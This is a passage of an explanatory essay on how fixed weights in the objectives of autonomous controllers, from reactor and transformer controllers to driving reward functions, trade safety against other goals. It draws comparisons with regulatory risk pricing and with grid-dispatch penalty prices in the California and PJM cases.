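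The table also contains a real case of compensation, under option 3. Reactor 2's pool temperature and header pressure are outside their normal ranges, but its average is still positive because the core exit temperature scores 0.86. Reactor 1's average is just below zero, so negative sums can occur even in a fairly ordinary fault.

Cetiner and colleagues count the result as a success for the utility method because it reversed the risk model's ranking of the two options. But it was too easy a test of the weights, because option 4 scores higher than option 3 on every attribute for both reactors, so any set of positive weights would have selected it. The published totals also omit the likelihood of success, though including it would change them to about 0.15 and 0.87 and leave the order unchanged. A harder test would compare two plans that are each better on some attributes, such as plans A and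 B.

Even with equal weights, steam header pressure counts twice in the total because the reactors share one header, while each core's exit temperature counts once.

### Later reactor controllers

There seems to be no later published set of weights for the PRISM controller. For another project, the Transformational Challenge Reactor, Oak Ridge National Laboratory judged that the best basis for autonomous control was a finite state machine, a program that moves between a fixed list of operating states according to explicit rules. The laboratory favored it because finite state machines had an established industrial record, in uses from robotics to self-driving cars, whereas methods that search for an optimal sequence of actions had seen little industrial use and posed a risk to the project's tight schedule.

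Muhlheim, who worked on both PRISM reports, has since returned to the use of risk assessment in operating decisions. *First-of-a-Kind Risk-Informed Digital Twin for Operational Decision Making* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin of the BWRX-300, a small reactor designed by GE Vernova Hitachi. A digital twin is a computer model, or set of models, of a physical plant. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to the supervisory control of a reactor cooled by molten salt, and takes the health of its components into account.

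Autonomous control has also been used on a working reactor, though for a much narrower task than choosing between recovery plans. NucNet reports that a team in Idaho Falls remotely adjusted the power of a research reactor at Purdue University to smooth out small fluctuations, without anyone on site having to move a control rod by hand.

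## How much safety does a given weight buy?

The PRISM controller's equal weights did not protect its nine variables equally, because a weight's effect depends on the score it multiplies. Weights set the rate at which one score can be traded for another. In the transformer's objective, efficiency has a weight of 0.3 and safety has 0.5, so one point of efficiency is worth 0.6 of a point of safety. Safety has the largest of the three weights, but we can't tell how safely the transformer will run unless we know what a point of each score represents.

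### What the transformer's weights allow

Full load raises the efficiency score by 0.05, which adds 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 to the total. A fire lowers the safety score from 1 to 0, which takes away 0.5. Let p be the probability that an hour at full load starts a fire, and assume for simplicity that reduced load carries no risk. Full load then has the higher expected total whenever

0.5 × p < 0.015, or p < 0.03

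So the controller will choose full load at any fire risk below 3% an hour. At 3% an hour, the chance of at least one fire in 24 hours is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

The weights also imply a price for a fire. Suppose the efficiency score uses the cost range of the small grid from earlier, £20,000 to £60,000 an hour. The £40,000 range is then worth 0.3 points. A fire is worth 0.5 points, so it counts the same as about £67,000 of running costs, even though a large transformer alone costs millions.

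The designers could instead choose an acceptable risk and calculate the weight from it. Limiting the risk to one fire in ten million hours (about 1,140 years) requires a safety weight of 0.015 / 0.0000001 = 150,000. If the weights must add up to 1, the safety weight is 0.999997 and the efficiency weight is 0.000002. A designer who adjusts weights by hand in steps of 0.1 would never reach these values.

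Changing the range of a score also changes the exchange rate. Suppose the designers extend the safety score to cover a region-wide blackout, which they consider a hundred times as bad as a fire. They put the blackout at 0, so a fire now scores 0.99 and lowers the total by only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 points. Full load still adds 0.015, so the controller would choose it even if a fire were certain. Adding the blackout has removed the protection against fires, even though it looks like a cautious step. The designers would have to multiply the safety weight by 100 to restore that protection.

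Published designs describe their weights by rank or share. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) gives the term for keeping a safe distance two-thirds of the weight on the non-terminal terms, on the grounds that the task is safety-critical. That term has a weight of 0.8, while progress and an auxiliary term have 0.2 each. But the safety term is limited to between −1 and 1, while the progress term depends on the distance covered since the last step. If that distance is in metres, a car that covers 5 m in a step gets 1.0 from progress, more than the 0.8 that the safety term can add at most. *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024) describes the weights on its collision and speeding penalties as "significant", but whether they are also depends on how much reward the car can get from the other terms.

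### When driving beats staying parked

For a car, the same calculation gives an answer in kilometres. Suppose the reward is 1 for each kilometre driven, minus a penalty of C for a crash, and a parked car scores 0. If the car crashes once every K kilometres on average, its expected reward per kilometre is

1 − C/K

This is positive when K is greater than C, so driving and parking score equally at one crash per C kilometres. With a penalty of 100, driving scores better than parking for any car that goes more than 100 km between crashes. At that threshold, a commuter who drives 50 km a day would crash every other day.

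Knox and colleagues use a more general version that also works when standing still has a cost or arrival earns a bonus. They compare three outcomes: a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and staying parked. They then find the probability of success, p, at which

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition guarantees that such a probability, p, exists when parking ranks between the other two outcomes. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance per crash by counting p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, adding the half-trip that ended in the crash, and multiplying by the length of a trip. For the simple reward above, a trip of L kilometres scores L if it succeeds and L/2 − C if it ends in a crash, and this method again gives C kilometres per crash.

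### Nine driving rewards from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues applied both comparisons to published research. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely, asking the researchers for details that the papers left out. In one of the ten, a collision appeared to be impossible. The other nine gave these scores:

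| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Finish the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| CARLA simulator benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving, learned partly from human drivers | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
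| Town driving along a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Seven of the nine rewards give a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. One example is the reward from the benchmark for CARLA, an open driving simulator. It adds 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts collision damage multiplied by 0.00002. Knox and colleagues treat damage as a number from 0 to 1, so a total wreck loses as many points as the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Straying fully into the other lane loses 2 points, 100,000 times as much.

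The intersection and crowd rewards put the outcomes in the right order, but their indifference points are still very low. The intersection reward deducts 10 for a collision and gives 1 for getting across, which makes driving and parking equally good at one crash per 0.11 km. The crowd reward has a much larger penalty, about 2,300 points at the car's average speed of 1.35 m/s. However, finishing the 40-metre trip gains about 89 points over standing still until time runs out, or some 2,200 points per kilometre. The penalty is therefore worth about one kilometre of driving, and the indifference point is 1.02 km per crash. (Their appendix prints −515.71 for this crash, but the indifference point they report follows from −2,342, which is what the reward formula gives.)

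Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported collisions. The worst age group was 16-to-17-year-olds, at about 75,000 km per crash when sober. Drunk drivers of that age had an estimated 37 times the risk, or a crash roughly every 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards set a stricter safety standard than the drunk teenager's driving. Even under the strictest, the crowd reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable. With a reward of 1 per kilometre, the crash penalty would need to be about 75,000 to set the standard at the sober teenager's level.

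These are rough estimates. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and trip lengths for several tasks, and they left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. The human figures also exclude collisions not reported to the police, and the racing game was never meant to meet road standards. In the crowd reward, the penalty grows with the square of the speed, so a crash at 10 m/s would carry a penalty of about 100,500 points, which would move the indifference point to about 45 km if everything else stayed the same. But none of these issues comes close to explaining a 2,000-fold gap.

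All nine rewards in the table score a finished trip well above a crash, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the reward for the remaining distance. Training on them therefore still discourages crashes when the car can drive safely, but it fails to do so when the alternative is not to drive. Human drivers sometimes leave the car at home in severe weather. Under seven of these rewards, no weather could be bad enough to make parking the better choice, because even a certain crash halfway through the trip scores higher. The forfeited reward also shrinks as the car nears its destination. Under the CARLA reward, a crash 10 m from the goal forfeits only about 10 points of progress.

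### Driving rewards since then

Collision penalties are still among the most common terms in driving rewards, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that designers either set the penalty by hand or scale it with damage or impact speed. It also found no standard that defines safety in a form designers could use for a reward. The two main candidates, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, deal with other aspects of safety.

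Some recent reward functions still fail the parking test. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives a reward of 1.5 for each unit of forward distance and 10 on arrival, and deducts 5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, the collision penalty cancels only 3.3 m of progress, so crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked on any trip longer than about 7 m. An extra reward for speed widens this gap.

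*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalizes hitting a pedestrian or cyclist more than hitting another vehicle. Its reward gives 25 for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. If only these terms count and staying parked scores 0, driving scores higher than parking when the car arrives on more than 29% of its trips and hits another vehicle on all the rest. The weights also make hitting two pedestrians as bad as hitting three vehicles, and hitting one pedestrian as bad as leaving the road.

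*SoftCTRL* (2024) trains a controller partly to imitate recorded human drivers. It caps the penalty for straying from the human's position at 20 per time step and deliberately sets the weight on each kind of collision to the same 20. This makes the trade-off easy to inspect, but a car that stays parked while the recorded driver moves away will soon reach the cap, and from then on each step of standing still receives the same penalty as a step in collision.

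These three examples show that researchers were still publishing rewards with very small penalties for a crash several years after Knox and colleagues' review. They are not a survey, so they can't show how common the problem is today. The calculations also cover only the rewards, and a controller may have a separate limit on risk.

### Why a large penalty can stop a learner from moving

A practical reason for small penalties is that large ones can prevent a controller from learning to drive. At the start of training, the controller drives badly and may crash every 50 metres. With a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of 75,000 per crash, each attempt earns about 0.05 and loses 75,000. The training algorithm soon settles on staying parked, which is the best policy for a driver that bad. But a parked car gets no practice, so the controller never becomes good enough for driving to score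 better than parking. Designers who adjust the weights until the car drives, as many do, will therefore tend to end up with a small penalty.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but reject small penalties as the remedy. The penalty that gets a beginner moving without making it reckless would have to rise as its driving improved, but the true reward describes the task and shouldn't depend on the driver's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, they suggest fixing the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, starting training well below it, and gradually raising the penalty to its true value.

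In the example, a penalty of 0.03 would be low enough for a controller early in training, because any car that averages more than 30 metres between crashes would gain more reward from driving than it loses in penalties. Once the car averages 10 km between crashes, the trainers could raise the penalty to 5, and so on up to 75,000. Only the final penalty determines what the finished controller is trained to optimize.

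This seems a good answer in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and listed a demonstration as future work. The last stage looks the hardest, because a car that crashes once in 75,000 km has to cover 750,000 simulated kilometres to produce ten crashes, and the training algorithm can learn little about an event that almost never occurs.

### How regulators put a price on risk

Many of these exchange rates went unnoticed because metres, collisions and degrees of steering have no common unit. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every attribute in money, so that the designer can add them up without separate weights. This requires a price for harm to people, and governments already publish one, called the value of a statistical life. It is the amount society would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation set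 it at $11.6 million in 2020. If a driverless taxi earned a profit of $1 per kilometre, a reward with this price would favour driving only if deaths were rarer than one per 11.6 million km.

Nuclear regulators have done such sums openly for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains its method in *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*. A person-rem is a unit of collective radiation dose, equal to one rem received by one person or a hundredth of a rem received by each of a hundred people. The price is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the estimated risk of a fatal cancer per person-rem:

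$9.0 million × 0.00058 ≈ $5,200 per person-rem (in 2014 dollars)

Suppose a filter would spare 10,000 people 0.01 rem each, or 100 person-rem in total. The benefit is worth $520,000, so a filter that costs $400,000 passes the test and one that costs $600,000 fails.

The NRC's price per person-rem depends heavily on judgement. When the commission first needed a price in the 1970s, published estimates ranged from $10 to $980. The commission found no consensus and adopted an interim value of $1,000, which it used until 1995. It then moved to $2,000, based on a statistical life worth $3 million. In February 2022 it issued a revision raising the price to $5,200. At the 1995 price, the $400,000 filter would have failed the cost-benefit test. Throughout, anyone could see both factors behind the price and dispute either one.

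Britain tilts the comparison towards safety. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", and a judgment of 1949, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*, excuses them from a measure only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry document that summarises the HSE's view, writes the test as a formula. An operator may leave a measure out if

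costs / benefits > disproportion factor

The HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives money values for the benefits, such as £530 for a minor illness that keeps someone off work for up to a week. The HSE has no algorithm for the factor and decides it case by case, but its guidance gives rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors used: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. By these figures, if a measure prevents £1 million of harm to the public, the operator must spend up to £2 million on it when the risk is low and up to £10 million when the risk is high.

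In a weighted sum, the disproportion factor would multiply the safety weight and grow with the risk. The transformer's weight is fixed, so a cut in the hourly fire risk from 3% to 2% counts exactly as much as a cut from 1% to zero.

### Limits alongside the price

Neither country relies on a price alone. The NRC first requires whatever it considers necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, and uses the dollar value to judge improvements beyond that level. Britain has legal limits on radiation doses and a 1988 framework that classes risks as intolerable, tolerable or broadly acceptable.

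Combining a limit with a price would also help the transformer's designers. At a saving of £2,000 an hour, the safety weight of 150,000 values a fire at £20 billion, which is far more than one could plausibly cost. The designers need that figure only because they are using the price to enforce a limit. They could instead price a fire at a realistic £20 million and separately forbid full load when the risk exceeds one fire in ten million hours. The separate limit is needed because the price alone would allow full load at risks of up to one fire in 10,000 hours.

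British regulators also set a level of risk below which they stop asking for further safety improvements. In its *Consultation Document – 2026 Safety Assessment Principles*, published in July 2026, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) proposed to raise this level for people outside a nuclear site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts of radiation a year. A weighted sum has no such level, so a controller with a very large safety weight would keep sacrificing its other objectives for tiny reductions in risk.

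The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that the nuclear industry has been doing just that. It calls the 0.02 target overly conservative, because the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, and says the target leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. But the government is also keeping the linear no-threshold model, in which every dose carries some risk, so the better argument is that the upgrades' health benefit is too small to justify their cost.

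The gross disproportion test is now in dispute. A government taskforce recommended in November 2025 that the law should require what is proportionate to the risk, and Burges Salmon, a law firm, notes that a court had earlier called the existing test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. If "proportionate" came to mean a factor close to 1, operators would have to spend about a tenth as much to reduce high public risks. The government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law by the end of 2026, and says the legal dose limits are not under review. An expert panel was due to report by June on how the nuclear industry should apply the three risk categories, but ONR was still waiting for its findings in July. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that some of the promised risk definitions were more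 than 90 days late.

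## What do fixed weights do under rare conditions?

Designers often set a controller's weights by trial, which can only account for conditions that come up during tuning. If the controller later meets a rare condition, one that seldom or never arose then, it applies the same weights to risks and rewards that nobody has checked them against.

### A normal day and a heat wave

Consider two versions of the transformer's controller. One has the original safety weight of 0.5 and the other has a safety weight of 50, while both keep the weights of 0.2 for reliability and 0.3 for efficiency. Suppose that on a normal day full load carries a fire risk of one in a million per hour. Full load gains 0.015 in efficiency, as before, and the expected loss from fires is:

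- 0.5 × 0.000001 = 0.0000005 with a safety weight of 0.5
- 50 × 0.000001 = 0.00005 with a safety weight of 50

Both losses are much smaller than 0.015, so both controllers run at full load every hour, and their records look identical. Any safety weight from 0 up to 15,000 would give the same result. The designers therefore can't tell from a year of normal days whether their safety term has any influence.

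Then a heat wave arrives. The fire risk at full load rises to 2% an hour. Everyone is running air conditioning, so reducing the load now leaves some customers without power, which costs 0.1 on the reliability score. With a weight of 0.2, that takes 0.02 off the total for reduced load, and the advantage of full load grows from 0.015 to 0.035. Dividing the advantage by the safety weight gives the highest fire risk that each controller accepts:

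| | Safety weight 0.5 | Safety weight 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk accepted on a normal day | 3% | 0.03% |
| Highest risk accepted in the heat wave | 7% | 0.07% |
| Choice on a normal day (risk 0.0001%) | full load | full load |
| Choice in the heat wave (risk 2%) | full load | reduced load |

Only the second controller reduces the load. Over six hours of such heat, the first one runs an 11% chance of a fire.

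Normal operation exposes safety weights that are too high. The weight of 150,000 from the earlier calculation allows at most one fire in ten million hours, so a controller with that weight would never use full load on a normal day. The operators would soon notice the extra cost and ask for a lower weight. Nobody complains about a weight that is too low until there is a fire. Designers who tune on normal days therefore have reasons to lower a safety weight and hardly any to raise it.

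### More to gain when the danger is greatest

The heat raised both the fire risk and the reward for staying at full load. As a result, the first controller's threshold for reducing the load moved from 3% to 7%. At a fire risk of 5%, it stays at full load in the heat wave, but it would reduce the load if only the fire risk had risen. Designers who tested it by raising the fire risk alone would see it reduce the load at 3% and would not learn that the threshold is more than twice as high in a heat wave.

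Power cuts in extreme heat can kill people, so a sensible operator might accept more risk in a heat wave and strain the equipment to avoid them. But the increase from 3% to 7% depends on the reliability weight, which the designers chose when reliability was hardly ever at stake, without deciding that 7% was acceptable.

The same coincidence can occur wherever one cause affects several attributes. For example, snow can make a delivery van late, which increases the benefit of driving fast, while also making fast driving more dangerous.

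### Sudden switching

So far the controller has had only two options. Suppose it can now set the load anywhere between reduced and full, and let x be 0 at reduced load and 1 at full load. If the benefits and the fire risk both rise in proportion to x, the expected total for the first controller in the heat wave is

U = constant + x × (0.035 − 0.5p)

where p is the fire risk at full load. When p is below 7%, the bracket is positive and the best x is 1. When p is above 7%, the bracket is negative and the best x is 0. The controller therefore never picks anything in between. It holds full load at a risk of 6.9% and makes the largest possible cut at 7.1%, and an operator watching it as the day gets hotter sees no gradual retreat that might serve as a warning. If the estimated risk hovers around 7%, the load swings back and forth between the two extremes.

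This abruptness comes from the linear scores in the example. If the fire risk instead rises with the square of x, the best setting is x = 0.035/p once p exceeds 3.5%, which is 70% of the range when p is 5% and half the range when p is 7%. Quadratic costs make a linear-quadratic regulator respond gradually for the same reason. Curved scores don't correct a bad weight, though, and the first controller still stays at full load when the risk is 2%.

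### Events too rare to appear in a simulation

Designers can run a simulation for far longer than they can watch a real transformer, but it may still be too short. Suppose an hour as dangerous as those in the heat wave comes up once in 100,000 hours on average, or about once in 11 years. The designers simulate 10,000 hours, which is nearly 14 months. If each hour is independent of the others, the chance that no such hour appears is

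(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

So about 90% of simulations of this length will contain no dangerous hour. The designers would need to simulate about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, for a 95% chance of at least one. Real hot hours also come in runs, so the same average number of hours falls into fewer episodes, and a simulation is even more likely to contain none.

The other 10% of simulations overestimate how often dangerous hours occur, since even one in 10,000 is ten times the true frequency. The designers therefore see either no problem or an exaggerated one, and neither result helps them choose a weight.

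Learning controllers have a further difficulty, because a dangerous hour usually passes without a fire. If the risk in such an hour is 2%, a fire breaks out once in five million hours overall. If no fire occurs during training, the safety score is 1 in every hour, whatever the controller does. The safety term then adds the same constant to every total, so it has no effect on which actions the controller learns to take. Raising the safety weight, even from 0.5 to 50 million, doesn't change the trained policy. The designers can avoid this part of the problem by basing the safety score on an estimate of the fire risk instead of on actual fires. Even then, the controller needs hot hours in its training to learn what to do in them.

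Designers can add rare conditions to the simulation on purpose, but they have to know which ones will reveal a bad weight.

### A crash on a nearly empty road

The most obvious candidates are the hardest-looking situations, such as heavy traffic for a driverless car. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, tested that assumption in a simplified driving simulator. A car had to merge into the leftmost lane among traffic cones and other vehicles that moved at constant speed. Its reward was a weighted sum of six features:

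- difference from the target speed
- steering and acceleration effort
- distance from the centre of the target lane
- closeness to other vehicles
- closeness to obstacles
- distance driven beyond the edge of the road

Usually a designer picks weights that work in a few scenes, finds a scene where they fail, and revises them. He and Dragan's method speeds up this cycle by proposing the next scene. It treats the designer's weights as evidence about the true weights, and as reliable only for the scenes the designer has already looked at. If the true weights are w, the method takes the probability that a designer would choose weights v to be

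P(v) ∝ exp(β × R)

Here R is the score, under w, of the driving that v produces in those scenes, and β measures how careful the designer is. Many sets of true weights usually remain plausible, so the method looks for the scene in which the designer's answer should narrow them down the most. In the transformer's case, normal days leave weights of 0.5 and 50 both plausible, but a heat wave separates them because they lead to different choices during one.

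He and Dragan compared their method with two simpler ones. The first picked scenes at random, and the second picked the most difficult scenes, measuring difficulty as the sum of 1/distance for every nearby vehicle and cone. With a simulated designer, their method found good weights faster than either, from six different starting scenes. In one case, the weights made the car crash on "a rather empty road with two human vehicles", a scene that was easy by the difficulty measure. The crowded scenes tended to be similar and produced few failures, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with them.

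They then asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over four rounds with each method. Since nobody knew the true weights, He and Dragan counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The weights the experts chose with He and Dragan's method led to the fewest violations on new scenes. Some of the scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures had none of these violations, such as near-collisions.

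This is good evidence that difficulty is a poor guide to where weights fail, though it comes from a small study. The experts all worked at the researchers' institution, and the simulated traffic never reacted to the car. The method also can't propose a scene that is missing from its library, so it will never propose a heat wave if the designers left heat waves out. He and Dragan also assume that some set of weights produces the right behaviour in every scene.

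### Penalty prices in electricity dispatch

Electricity markets provide real cases of fixed weights under rare conditions. Every few minutes, a grid operator's software calculates which power plants should run to minimise total cost without overloading any line. When no plan can satisfy every limit, preset penalty prices determine which limit the software violates. These cases show how preset weights settle a rare conflict, but they provide no evidence about how training goes wrong, because the software solves a written optimisation problem afresh each time and has no trained policy.

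The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, explained its penalty prices in *Parameter Tuning for Uneconomic Adjustments in the MRTU Market Optimizations* (2008), before it introduced a new market design. The market software gives each limit a slack variable, like the one that measured degrees above 90 °C for the cable, and multiplies it by a penalty price. It does the same for deliveries that a buyer or seller has committed to at any market price. The larger the penalty price, the longer the software protects that limit or delivery. CAISO set these prices far outside the range of ordinary bids so that the software would use every available bid before it broke a limit. Because the penalty prices have no economic meaning, a second calculation sets the prices that people pay.

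The 2008 paper warns that high penalty prices can have unintended consequences in extreme cases. Suppose a line is 1 MW over its limit, and the only plant offering to reduce its output is so far away that cutting 100 MW there takes just 1 MW off the line. If each megawatt cut costs $40 (an invented figure), relieving the line costs $4,000. The software makes the cut if the penalty price is $5,000 per megawatt, but leaves the line overloaded if it is $3,000. CAISO notes that a human operator would not make such a large change at a distant plant for so little effect.

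If the penalty price is lowered, the software might overload lines in its plan instead of starting expensive plants that could relieve them, and those plants might not be ready when operators needed them. So CAISO had to find values high enough to protect the lines and low enough to avoid absurd plans. It settled on values through repeated testing, aiming to reproduce the order of priorities in its published rules. CAISO's *Tariff Amendment to Adjust Shift Factor Threshold* (2023) describes a separate rule for distant plants, under which the software ignores a plant's effect on a congested line if that effect is below 2%, and proposes to adjust this threshold.

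### California's blackouts of August 2020

On 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heat wave across the western United States, CAISO ordered power cuts because of a system-wide shortage for the first time since 2001. It called for cuts of about 1,000 MW on the first evening and 500 MW on the second. Utilities began restoring power after about an hour on the first day and about 20 minutes on the second.

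*Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), by CAISO's independent market monitor, found that in each of the three hours with power cuts, close to 3,000 MW of exports to neighbouring areas ranked above local demand, although no capacity contracts backed them. These exports had cleared the previous day's market, and the rules automatically gave such exports one of the highest priorities on the day itself. CAISO's software protected them with penalty prices of $1,050 or $1,100 per megawatt-hour, and protected local demand with a separate, lower-ranked penalty price. This ranking mattered only when there was too little power for both.

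As with the transformer, several pressures coincided. The heat raised demand in California and in neighbouring areas, and in the days before the power cuts, traders offered to buy growing volumes of California's exports, either at very high prices or at any price. The heat also lowered the output of gas-fired plants. Roughly 1,870 MW of contracted gas capacity was unavailable during the power cuts, and the monitor attributes almost half of that to the heat.

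But the priorities were only one cause of the blackouts. The monitor agreed with a joint investigation by CAISO and two state agencies that there was "no single root cause". It also listed planning rules based on an average year's peak demand, an outage that cut imports from the Pacific Northwest by about 650 MW, the sudden loss of several large gas units, and rules that overestimated how much power would be available after sunset. According to T&D World's *CAISO, CPUC, CEC Issue Final Report*, the agencies' final analysis attributes the blackouts to extreme weather, supply planning and market practices.

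The exports were three times as large as the first evening's power cut, but stopping them might not have prevented the cut. CAISO's operators had the authority to curtail exports by hand, but curtailed only about 90 MW on 14 August and 30 MW on 15 August. They had reason to be cautious, because cutting an export can force a cut to an import on the same connection, and neighbours who lose power without warning may refuse to help later. California was also receiving an average of more than 1,300 MW from a shared western market during the power cuts on 14 August.

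On 5 September, CAISO changed the rule so that exports that cleared the day-ahead market ranked above local demand only if they also passed a check that there would be enough physical supply to support them. Over the next three days, this reduced scheduled exports by up to 1,500 MW in some hours. There were no more power cuts through 7 September, although forecast demand was at times higher than in mid-August. The monitor believes the new rule played a key role in improving supply on those days, but notes that market conditions also differed.

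During a shortage, a preset ranking placed uncontracted exports above local customers, and the operator judged this serious enough to change the ranking within three weeks. We can't tell how much an earlier change would have shortened the power cuts.

### A peninsula with one line missing

PJM runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern U.S. states. Its real-time market uses a default penalty price of $2,000 per megawatt-hour for overloaded lines. The software keeps a line within its limit if it can do so at or below that price. If it can't, the penalty sets the price of congestion, which becomes part of the local price of electricity.

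Three lines normally serve Virginia's Northern Neck peninsula. In January 2022, PJM took one of them out of service for a rebuild that it expected to last about two years. PJM's *Proposed Amendment to the Transmission Constraint Penalty Factor* (2022) reports that the peninsula had only one set of small gas turbines that could relieve overloads on the remaining lines. On cold mornings, the overload remained even with these turbines at full output, so the congestion price went to $2,000. During the day, local solar panels lowered demand for power from the grid and the congestion disappeared.

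The price therefore switched as abruptly as the transformer's load does at 7%. When the turbines could barely control the overload, their offers set the price, but a small rise in demand then raised it to $2,000. In *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. FERC*, a later case about this penalty, the court gave $300 as a typical congestion price. It also noted that the penalty applied in 8% of five-minute intervals over fourteen days of the outage, or about 27 hours.

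PJM designed the $2,000 price to make people respond by generating more power, using less or building new lines, but nobody on the Northern Neck could. Customers had registered only 0.1 MW of demand that they could switch off in an emergency, and PJM estimated that relieving the line would take more than 1,000 times as much. A new power plant would take years to build, and by then the rebuilt line would have made it unnecessary. PJM's rules let it lower the penalty only when enough relief was available at a lower cost, a restriction that it told the regulator "ties PJM's hands".

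The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) agreed in February 2022 and suspended the penalty on the peninsula until the line was back in service. PJM then raised the line's limit in its pricing software just enough for the turbines' offers to set the price. Operators ran the physical grid as before. The Northern Neck case is therefore about unnecessary cost to consumers, and it provides no evidence that the fixed penalty made the grid less safe.

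Citadel, an energy trading firm, challenged the suspension. The D.C. Circuit's *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. FERC* (2023) upheld it, with one judge dissenting, on the grounds that the penalty had raised prices without any matching benefit. FERC had also been divided. Danly (2022), in *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, disputed his colleagues' claim that the congestion was unresolvable, arguing that none had occurred since 15 March and that an upgrade to another line had significantly alleviated the problem. The majority had considered that upgrade too speculative.

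FERC's majority replied to Danly that congestion could still return when demand rose in summer or winter. PJM (2025) later reported no further congestion on the peninsula between the end of July and late October 2025, partly because work on the lines was complete. Danly was right about the upgrade, although mild weather also helped before the work was finished. The dispute shows how hard it is to decide, during a rare condition, whether a fixed weight has stopped serving its purpose or needs more time to work.

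### Why operators want fixed prices

The first good reason for grid operators to fix these prices in advance is predictability. PJM did not let the penalty set prices until 2019, after FERC had required grid operators to publish their penalty prices and say when they would apply. According to the D.C. Circuit, FERC wanted market participants to see how an operator's actions during congestion would affect what they paid. Someone deciding whether to build a power plant needs to know what it will earn in a shortage. If the operator might suspend high prices whenever they occur, the plant becomes a worse investment, and the next shortage becomes more likely. Citadel made a version of this argument when it said the suspension created regulatory uncertainty.

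Equal treatment is another reason. US law forbids electricity rates that discriminate unduly between similar customers, so PJM had to argue that no other part of its grid was in the same position as the Northern Neck. A published number applies to everyone, whereas an operator who can change it during a crisis also chooses who pays. After the blackouts, CAISO's market monitor recommended that neighbouring grids jointly review their rules on cutting exports, with the goal of treating each other's exports equally.

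Fixed prices can also discourage manipulation. CAISO warned in 2008 that if its software made inflexible schedules look cheap, companies would submit more of them, even for plants that could easily adjust their output. Some could then profit by selling the same power back at a better price when the real limits applied.

These arguments are strongest where people base their plans on the weights. Investors don't decide whether to build a power plant based on the safety weight in a single transformer's controller, so the controller's designers can change that weight without disrupting investors' plans. But operators still need to predict what the controller will do next, which is a reason for caution about weights that change while it runs.

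PJM suggested a compromise in its 2022 request. Its rules left no way to deal with the Northern Neck except a special application to FERC, so it proposed to consider a general "circuit breaker" for the penalty price. The penalty would stay fixed and public, and a published rule would specify when to stop applying it. With such a rule, PJM could have acted without waiting for the regulator. But the conditions under which the penalty stops working would still have to be described in advance, and in January 2022 PJM knew of no other place on its grid with the same problem.

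## Which good behaviours can no set of weights produce?

He and Dragan's method for finding failures assumes that some set of weights produces the right behaviour in every scene. That assumption can be false. Even if a designer lists the right attributes and scores them accurately, there may be no set of weights that produces the behaviour everyone involved would choose.

### A balanced plan that never wins

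Suppose a grid controller has three plans for the next hour, each scored from 0 to 1 on two attributes:

| Plan | Efficiency | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

All three plans are on the Pareto front, since none beats another on both attributes. Many operators would pick plan 2, because each of the others gives up one aim completely. Let w be the weight on efficiency and 1 − w the weight on safety. Plan 1 scores w, plan 2 scores 0.4 and plan 3 scores 1 − w. Since either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, plan 1 or plan 3 outscores plan 2 under every set of weights.

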